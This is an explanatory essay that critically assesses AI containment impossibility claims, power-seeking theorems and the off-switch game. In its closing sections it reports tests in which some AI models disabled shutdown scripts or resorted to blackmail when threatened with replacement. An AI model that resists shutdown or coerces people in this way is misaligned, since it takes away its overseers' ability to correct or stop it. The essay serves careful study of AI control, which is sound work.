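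This result contradicts the Chandra model less sharply than it might seem to. In that model, even a naive user talking to an always-flattering factual bot tends to drift towards the truth as long as she is less than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood. Participants showed their leaning by choosing between two options, so we can't tell how many were surer than that. The result is strong evidence against the public claim that flattery pushes whoever encounters it towards delusion. It has little bearing on rare disasters, because an experiment of this size would probably include only one or two people from a group that makes up a thousandth of all users, and their answers would barely change the average.

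## The halting problem and the claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) correctly proves that no program can decide, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. The paper had circulated as a preprint since 2016, and many readers took it to mean that nobody could ever keep a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) under control, which the theorem does not imply.

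### Why no program can predict every program

Some computer programs halt and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, while a program that keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number does not. It is harder to tell whether a program adapted from an example in Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) halts. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It therefore halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is false. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Running the program might one day show that it halts, but could not show that it runs forever.

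The halting problem is to write a program that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly reports whether that program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Suppose there were such a program, called Halts. A second program, Contrary, could then take the text of any program P and use Halts to predict whether P halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts predicts that P will halt, and stops if Halts predicts that P will run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong.

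Only the checker that Contrary was built around is certain to fail on it, and a different checker may predict it correctly. Turing proved that every checker fails on some program. This is weaker than the claim that every checker fails on the same program, which is false. Any program on a given input either halts or runs forever, so either a checker that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right about it. One of these two checkers is right about the Goldbach program, although nobody knows which.

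Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result from halting to behaviour in general. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is ever printing the word "hello". For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I silently and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect "hello" checker would solve the halting problem. A similar construction works for every such property. The theorem applies only to behaviour. A program can easily check facts about another program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

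### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this construction to harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running a program R on data D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a program called HaltHarm with two steps. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
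3. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts on I, so it does harm exactly when T halts.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts, for every T and every I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control program that blocks any program that would do harm and allows all others. This standard is demanding because the control program must never block anything harmless. A control program that blocks everything therefore doesn't count as a solution, even though it prevents all harm.

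The halting theorem is about all programs, so it does not directly apply to a single program such as a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. They conclude that containment is "incomputable".

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" qualifies its impossibility result in places. It explains that no single algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, and that approximate methods would leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Its example is busy beavers, the simple machines that write the most symbols before halting for their size. No algorithm can identify them at every size, but the answer for a particular size may still be found. The five-state case was open when the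 paper appeared, and an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

### From "no universal checker" to "no safe system"

The paper's abstract is much less careful, concluding that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". The Max Planck Society's press release for the journal version, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further in its headline and in its claim that control would be "fundamentally impossible". Further down, it gives the accurate version of the claim, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm.

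Motherboard had already reported in 2016 that once an AI becomes superintelligent "it will be impossible to contain it". The reporter added that this was theory, and that people might still be able to build an algorithm that behaves properly even if another algorithm can't predict what it will do. Alfonseca was doubtful, and replied that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligent AI never harmed anyone. He may be right, but he presented this as his belief, and the theorem does not establish it.

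The popular accounts replaced "no procedure decides safety for every program" with "no advanced system can be shown safe". This is the mistake of treating Contrary as a program that defeats every checker. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected soon after the journal version appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem to a result in logic. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise study particular programs, and often write them to be easier to analyse.

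The confusion persists in milder forms. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that lecturers use Rice's theorem to teach students that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems "can never be total". The theorem does rule out a tool that correctly judges every program, but it does not rule out proving such a guarantee for one particular system.

### Does the added assumption rescue the argument?

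CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues saw this gap and added their assumption to close it. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This reply was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because many current AI agents routinely write and run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that this makes the agents' safety undecidable.

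The main example is an agent called a relay. It runs one program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a second, dangerous one. If the first program can run any code the user supplies, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent will reach the dangerous step. This assumption turns a theorem about all programs into a theorem about all inputs to one system.

But the relay is dangerous because its designer gave it a dangerous second step. The ability to run arbitrary programs does not by itself make a system impossible to verify. An operating system runs whatever programs its users install, and it can block a program from deleting a protected file without predicting the attempt. This kind of control works when the harm is an action that the system can recognise and block. Alfonseca and colleagues assume harm of this kind, since their model represents it as an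 explicit instruction.

Real computers also have limited memory, and agents usually run their tools with a time limit. A time limit makes the relay predictable, because the first program either finishes or times out, and in both cases the agent moves on to the dangerous one. Franco and Gershenson show that safety in general becomes decidable if memory, time and the size of stored values are all limited and a program can recognise which requests are dangerous.

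Decidable problems can still be very hard. Franco and Gershenson prove that this one is PSPACE-complete, so solving it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. A checker that can only observe an agent's choices, without reading its code, may have to look at every situation the agent could reach. For an agent that remembers ten entries, each with ten possible values, that is slightly more than ten billion situations. These figures again describe the hardest agents. Verifying that an agent will not use a dangerous tool requires no search if the agent has no access to one.

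Pérez-Acle tested how often the hard cases arise by chance. He generated 2.2 million short random programs and excluded those whose behaviour he could not determine. About 1.6 percent of the rest eventually performed a forbidden operation, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of these. Programs that defeat a checker exist, but someone usually has to write them deliberately.

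A hostile superintelligence might do that, so random programs are a poor guide to the danger it would pose. However, a gatekeeper can demand a proof of safety with every program and refuse any program that comes without one. The gatekeeper might then reject some safe programs, but a hostile author could not get an unsafe one accepted, as long as the proof checker works and checks the right property.

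### What verified software shows

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. A well-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. A kernel runs other people's programs, so seL4 shows that a system that runs arbitrary code can be verified. The proof covers how the kernel responds to those programs, even though nobody can predict what every one of them will do.

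Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification but dismiss it because they consider it limited to highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. The restrictions have loosened since then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Trusting them doesn't require trusting Claude because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

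EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, but only for particular entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. Testing could never have established this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs within that size limit. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and the proofs do not cover hardware that behaves differently from the model.

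Neither project comes close to verifying how a trained neural network will behave in the open world. A proof would need a precise statement of what the system must not do and a model of the world it acts in, and nobody knows how to write either for a system that advises millions of people or runs a company's computers. Franco and Gershenson note that people don't even agree on what is dangerous, since Alice may call a program safe if it harms only Bob. Alfonseca and colleagues treat harm as a single labelled routine, so their model leaves out this difficulty, which is probably the largest obstacle to proving an AI system safe. The halting problem is not the obstacle for a language model, because the model does a fixed, limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces.

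### Later impossibility claims

Other researchers have since offered more general impossibility results, including some about why language models state falsehoods. One of the most sweeping, Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe AI. Yao calls them "an airtight case", but later writes that the result is "not a declaration of impossibility".

One of the pillars is a proof that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, so again the worst cases probably take exponentially long. The construction resembles HaltHarm. It turns any logical formula into an AI policy that is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. Some policies are therefore extremely hard to check, but a developer may be able to build one that is easier to check.

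Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input to a system, but it doesn't suggest that every system is as hard to check as the hardest one.

Yao also argues that safe policies have zero volume among all possible policies, so training would almost never find one. The proof sketch starts from the observation that the boundary between safe and unsafe policies has zero volume. But a region can have volume even if its boundary has none, just as an island has area though its coastline has none. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold, whereas random sampling would almost certainly never hit a set with zero volume. The simulated policies are simpler than the networks in the theorem, so these results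 don't refute it, but Yao is wrong to present them as support.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof is about statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". For large n, no sound checker can prove such a statement about any prompt. If one could, a program shorter than n bits could search for the first prompt with such a proof and print it, which would make the statement false.

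This is a known result about how far text can be compressed. It does not establish the claim about guardrails, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The general claim is false, because no prompt gets past a filter that blocks every prompt, even though such a filter is useless. Vassilev may still be right about today's chatbots, and the evidence for that is the long record of successful attacks he cites. His advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the filters is sensible with or without the theorem.

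Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a fixed system at a given moment. He argues, also correctly, that no algorithm can decide for every system that rewrites itself whether its next version will still be safe. But a particular system could be designed to adopt only changes proven safe. It would have to reject some harmless improvements, which Gumbau Mezquita regards as a sacrifice of generality. He does not show that such a system would be too limited to be useful.

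*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey by two researchers sympathetic to such results, also found that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. Yampolskiy prominently argues that people cannot control advanced AI, but the survey lists his own theorem to that effect as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and adds that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept the containment theorem as proved and conclude that such results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong if it includes guarantees about individual programs, since seL4 has one for the properties its proof covers.

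### Designing for checkability

Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem rules out a universal safety checker, meaning a tool that correctly sorts every possible program into safe and unsafe. More computing power would not make one possible. Developers who want guarantees therefore have a reason to build systems that particular methods can check, instead of building a system first and hoping that a checker will work on it.

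Pérez-Acle describes how this already works in the Linux operating system, which lets users add small programs to its kernel. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. He also recommends writing rules so that a finite record can confirm compliance. For example, a record can confirm that a program published a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never take a forbidden action.

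The drawback is that the check rejects some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's smallest simulated systems, which have three internal states, a crude rule that bans any system containing the forbidden operation admitted 71.9 percent of the safe ones. With five states, the share fell to 47.3 percent. Better rules would admit more. For programs of unlimited size, every sound rule rejects infinitely many safe programs, but the theorem does not establish what share of the programs people want to run would be among them.

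## Power-seeking theorems and the claim that AI will seek power

The containment theorem is about whether one program can recognise another as harmful. It gives no reason to expect an AI to do harm when nobody designed it to. A common argument for expecting such harm is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI will seek power whatever its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. It proves that, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most goals make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The main critics accept the proofs but dispute whether "most" and "power", as the theorems define them, have much to do with AI systems that developers train for a purpose.

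### The informal thesis

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, warned that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves, unless these were explicitly counteracted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people earn money to spend it. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case, an AI that turns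 the whole planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Bostrom was fairly careful not to overstate these tendencies. He wrote that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care about it "instrumentally to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also disliked the word "drive", because people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any drive to do so.

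The weak step in the argument is the inference from "power would be useful to an AI" to "the AI will seek power". In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether something is rational to pursue depends on what it would require giving up, the chance of success and the alternatives. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

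### States, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts for rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and action alone determine the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

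A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, so at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. As γ approaches 1, the agent's choices depend mostly on the long-run average reward.

In Pac-Man, for example, each arrangement of the maze, the player and the ghosts is a state, and the usual rewards are points. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules fixed but vary the rewards, so that any state might have the highest reward. They then work out which moves are optimal across many reward functions.

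They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the reward that an optimal agent could expect from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is an average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

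Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a state. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. With n such states the power is n/(n + 1), so each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before.

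The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which Turner and colleagues admit has an odd consequence. One possible policy is to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery.

### What "most" means

A state's power depends on which rewards are likely. If shutdown is the only state that ever carries a reward, it is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that does not depend on choosing one distribution over reward functions, so they count permutations. Permuting a reward function means reassigning the same rewards among the states, and the set of all such rearrangements is called an orbit. A claim such as "going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many members of every orbit favour right as favour left.

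"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main results. First, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer. One state has more options than another if its available futures include a copy of the other's, after relabeling the states. Second, when an agent chooses between two branches and the futures down one include a copy of the futures down the other, taking the larger branch is optimal for most reward functions.

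Both results hold at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that the results require hard to satisfy. A further theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that maximise long-run average reward. It implies that when such agents can choose among several states where they could stay forever, they tend not to end up in any particular one. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave once it enters, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

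Suppose, for example, that an agent cares only about average reward and must go left or right. Going left leads to permanent shutdown, and going right leads to a hallway with three rooms, where the agent must pick one and stay for good. If the designer assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown and 6, 3 and 0 to the rooms, the agent goes left. But those four rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, which make up the reward function's orbit. Shutdown gets the 10 in only 6 of them. One of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so going right is best for 18 of the 24 reward functions.

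In the general proof, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first room turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours going right. Each function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. This guarantees only that at least half of the functions favour right. The margin of 18 to 6 comes from having three rooms to swap with.

If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. With a thousand endings, that probability would be 1/1,000. Pac-Man has many thousands of endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive in it, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

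### The Dreamland problem

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the same way of counting to reach a very different conclusion. He describes a closed network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can move freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep.

Suppose the fork in the example gets a third branch, which leads to a Dreamland with 12 states, and that the agent can stay in whichever one it likes. There are now 16 endings instead of 4. With independent, identically distributed rewards, the best ending is in Dreamland with probability 12/16. The chance that the agent goes to one of the three rooms drops from 3/4 to 3/16, although nothing about the rooms has changed. (In his own version Dreamland replaces the shutdown state, which would make the figure 12/15.)

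| How the endings are counted | Shutdown | Dreamland | One of the three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Dreamland is added | 1/4 | – | 3/4 |
| Every state in Dreamland is a separate ending | 1/16 | 12/16 | 3/16 |
| All of Dreamland is one ending | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two answers, each with a drawback. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike Dreamland's states are and value them all about the same. He has some sympathy for the second answer, but defenders who give it can no longer predict behaviour by counting states. They had expected AI systems to avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state among many.

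The first answer seems less of a problem than he suggests. Dreamland has to contain more endings than the rest of the world offers, and an AI at large in the world could in principle reach any arrangement of matter, including every computer that might host a Dreamland. The second answer is a more serious problem. The last two rows of the table describe the same building and differ only in how finely they divide one part of it. The theorems don't determine the right division, just as geometry doesn't determine whether to spread squares evenly by side length or by area.

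In later work on this problem, Turner points out that designers reward things an agent can observe, such as dots eaten or goals scored, and that most permutations of such a reward function are implausible because no simple rule generates them. When rewards depend only on a few features of the world, the count should cover permutations of those features instead of states. Counting this way can strengthen the tendency to seek power. In one of his small grids, the left path leads only to a triangle and the right path leads to a circle and a star. If only shapes matter, at least two-thirds of the permutations favour going right, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half. Counting this way can also remove the tendency. An agent whose reward falls with everything it owns learns to throw its resources away, and if goals can depend on the entire history of an agent's actions and observations,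 the tendency disappears completely.

### What training produces

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide up the states, the count would still give equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards to them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

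Thorstad (2026) makes this his main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent acts on the values it has, so permutations of those values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 give a crime the highest value. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that adding more crimes to the list would have made him more likely to commit one.

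This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as forecasts. How reassuring it is depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's, and his evidence for that is thinner. He accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys for their own sake. He thinks such mistakes become rarer in systems that have learned from most of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and explained why.

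Two follow-up papers had already tried to bring the theorems closer to trained systems. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their version instead requires a decision-maker to be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If most of the outcomes require power, then most settings lead a retargetable decision-maker to seek power. This covers many agents that choose imperfectly, but it is still a claim about the proportion of settings. Thorstad quotes their remarks on trained agents, which they introduce with "Here is some speculation".

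Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar went further in 2023 by assuming that an agent has learned a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Many goals can fit the same rewards, because they differ only in situations that never came up in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

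This answers part of the objection. An agent is unlikely to have values that training would have penalised, but it could have any of several that training did not distinguish. The argument still assumes that these remaining goals treat unfamiliar states as interchangeable. But a system that has accepted shutdown in a thousand offices will probably accept it in the next one, because neural networks carry over patterns from familiar cases to similar new ones. Experiments are needed to determine how far they do so and when they stop.

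### Where the theorems apply

Even for optimal agents with randomly drawn rewards, the theorems cover fewer situations than their informal summaries suggest. Turner and colleagues note that their results concern finite, fully observable environments, and that real tasks are rarely like that. Critics on online forums have listed further limits that they think the paper did not explain well enough.

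Reversible actions are one case that the theorem about forks does not cover, because it applies only when the agent cannot come back and take the other branch. If a robot can step into a side room and step out again, entering the room closes off no options, so the theorem has no bearing on whether the robot will go in. Cycles can cause a similar problem, since an agent that can circle back has not really chosen between two separate futures.

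Randomness can also break the symmetry the theorems require. One branch must contain an exact copy of the other, with the same probabilities. If a door jams 1 percent of the time on one side and 2 percent on the other, the copy is no longer exact. Turner and colleagues state that their theorems apply to environments with randomness, but concede that irregular randomness makes the symmetry hard to satisfy. They leave "almost similar" branches to future work.

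The theorem about average reward also describes where agents end up, not how they get there. It implies that under most reward functions, a robot would not idle forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, though it may still pass through or pause there.

Even within the model, optimal agents do not always seek power, because the more powerful option is sometimes the worse choice for most goals. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's follow-up post to an early account of the theorems, gives an example that Rohin Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college afterwards, so trade school keeps all three careers open. Under evenly spread rewards, it has a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for college. But two-thirds of the time the best career is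 one of the two that require college, and going to trade school first only delays it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves the general point with the same numbers.

### From keeping options open to taking over

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs more than agents preferring to keep their options open. According to Thorstad, it also needs the premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Wanting something doesn't imply pursuing it to that extreme, since most people want money, but few rob banks to get it and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

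The model contains one agent and no people, so power in the technical sense does not mean power over anyone. A person who learns to drive gains power by this definition without taking any from others, and an AI might gain it in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal account of whether an agent that seeks power in their sense usually takes it from others. They conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources at others' expense, but label this an extrapolation.

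Avoiding shutdown is not taking over either. Thorstad observes that shutdown avoidance enters the usual argument at a late stage, as a reply to people who say that we could just switch off a dangerous AI. It explains why stopping a system that is already trying to disempower people might be difficult, not why the system would try. He is right about the logic. Still, the ability to switch off a faulty machine is one of the main safeguards people have, and a system that resisted would be a serious problem even if all it wanted was to finish its filing. The theorems don't settle how likely that is, since nobody in the model presses a button. (The off-switch game, by contrast, includes a human player.)

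An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, bears more directly on harm because it shows when an agent will strip a region of its resources, which would be bad for people living there. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent resources to move among them. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever the resources gained let it do better elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some limit c, it will still strip it when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

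Thorstad accepts this but finds it unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He also notes that somebody chooses the number that represents the agent's concern for each region, so designers could give the human region a large one, and the agent would then move resources towards people. That reply assumes that designers can reliably make an AI care about what they intend, which many safety researchers doubt. The theorem doesn't support either side, because it takes the agent's concerns as given.

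Gallow asks what would follow if an AI's desires really were a random draw. In his model, the AI's desires assign a number to every way the world could be, and no world has a head start over any other. For a one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, he proves that such desires are just as likely to favour either act. Acquiring resources is no likelier than leaving them alone. He does find three biases:

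- The AI leans towards acts that leave less to chance. In his illustration with three acts, the most predictable one is best about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent.
- It leans towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected.
- It leans towards acts that give it more choices later.

The third bias fits the hallway example. If the agent had to choose between shutdown and one particular room, it would have an even chance of avoiding shutdown. That chance rises to 3 in 4 because the agent can pick among three rooms later. But having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. A bias toward predictability can also work against items on Bostrom's list, since an AI that improves its own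 reasoning cannot easily predict its later choices.

Even the second bias is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by a team that includes Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a country that seeks power does not necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

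Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. But he also proves that, in a one-off choice among n acts, an AI with randomly drawn desires will choose any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). If one of four available acts were catastrophic, such an AI would choose it with a probability of at least one in eight, which would be alarming even without instrumental convergence. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether an AI's goals will resemble a random draw, which Gallow grants for the sake of argument but gives reasons to doubt.

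### "Provably" and "often"

Turner first announced the results in a post titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy then pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his theorems. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he agreed that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought" and said he would soften the earlier language. He knew of no error in the proofs, but they did not support a general statement that agents seek out the states with the most power. Later versions of the post's title replaced "Provably" with "Often".

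Turner and colleagues write that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, but in the same discussion they write that "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." A reader who has forgotten that "generally" refers to a count of permutations will take this as a prediction about machines.

In one talk on AI risk, the speaker simplified the theorems, saying that for a large class of objectives, a system has a strong reason to reach states that give it many more options. A commenter who had spent a long time on the proofs replied that very few people probably understood the main theorems or knew which environments they covered. Understanding them takes about 20 definitions that build on one another, and the commenter thought the missing explanations made the results look more impressive than they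 were.

Turner himself now calls one premise a misconception, namely that a reward function specifies a goal that the trained system then pursues. He thinks rewards during training reinforce some patterns of computation in a network and weaken others, and that what goals the finished system has, if any, is a separate question. If he is right, even a perfect count of reward functions would not count the goals that AI systems end up with.

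A defender can fairly reply that the theorems only formalised a tendency, as "tend to" in the paper's title suggests. Several prominent scientists had dismissed the fear of power-seeking machines as a projection of human instincts onto software. The agents in the theorems have no instincts, yet many of them avoid shutdown because more of the outcomes they might be rewarded for require staying on. The theorems therefore refute the claim that only a humanlike lust for power could lead a machine to resist being switched off, but they do not establish that any actual machine will resist.

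### What tests of real systems add

Only observation can show how often actual AI systems seek power, and some observations now exist. In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled the script. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, o3 still disabled it in a few runs, and OpenAI's codex-mini and o4-mini did so in some runs, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied. That year Anthropic placed models from several developers in a simulated company where an executive planned to replace them, and many of them resorted to blackmail in some runs.

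Models in the Anthropic test often wrote that blackmail was unethical before doing it. This weakens the inference from GPT-4o's sensible answer about tumours, because a model can give the right moral verdict and still act against it. But the differences between models are evidence against any claim about AI systems in general. The models in the shutdown test all faced the same choice with the same endings, so counting endings would predict the same behaviour from all of them.

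Both tests were artificial, and neither shows why the models acted as they did. Palisade suggested that training on maths and programming problems may reward getting around obstacles more than following instructions. A model with that habit would disable a shutdown script without valuing its future options. Developers would need a different remedy for it than for a model deliberately protecting its goals.

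## The off-switch game and the claim that uncertain machines will accept shutdown

The power-seeking theorems describe a machine with no person present to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) adds that person and reaches a much more hopeful result. It proves that a robot will let a person switch it off if its goal is to serve her preferences, it is unsure what they are, and she never makes a mistake. Stuart Russell, a co-author and a leading figure in the debate about AI risk, has since called such a robot "provably beneficial" in slides for his talks. The proof is correct, but when the robot is already confident about what she wants, an error rate of little more than 1 percent in her answers can reverse the result.

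### One robot, one human, one decision

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what changes if the robot's goal is to achieve what its owner values, but it does not know exactly what that is.

In their game, the robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room. The action is worth U to the human. She knows this number, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

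- It can act without asking, which amounts to disabling the switch. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. If the human lets it go ahead, she gets U. If she switches it off, she gets 0.

The robot's payoff always equals the human's, so they have no conflict of interest. A rational human, in the paper's sense, allows the action if U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise.

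Deferring to a rational human therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting at once captures the same gains but also incurs the losses, and switching off avoids the losses but gives up the gains. The paper's first theorem gives the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices:

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the expected gain the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the expected loss the human's veto prevents. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could help or harm, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly best.

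Russell illustrates this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with an assistant, Rob, that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

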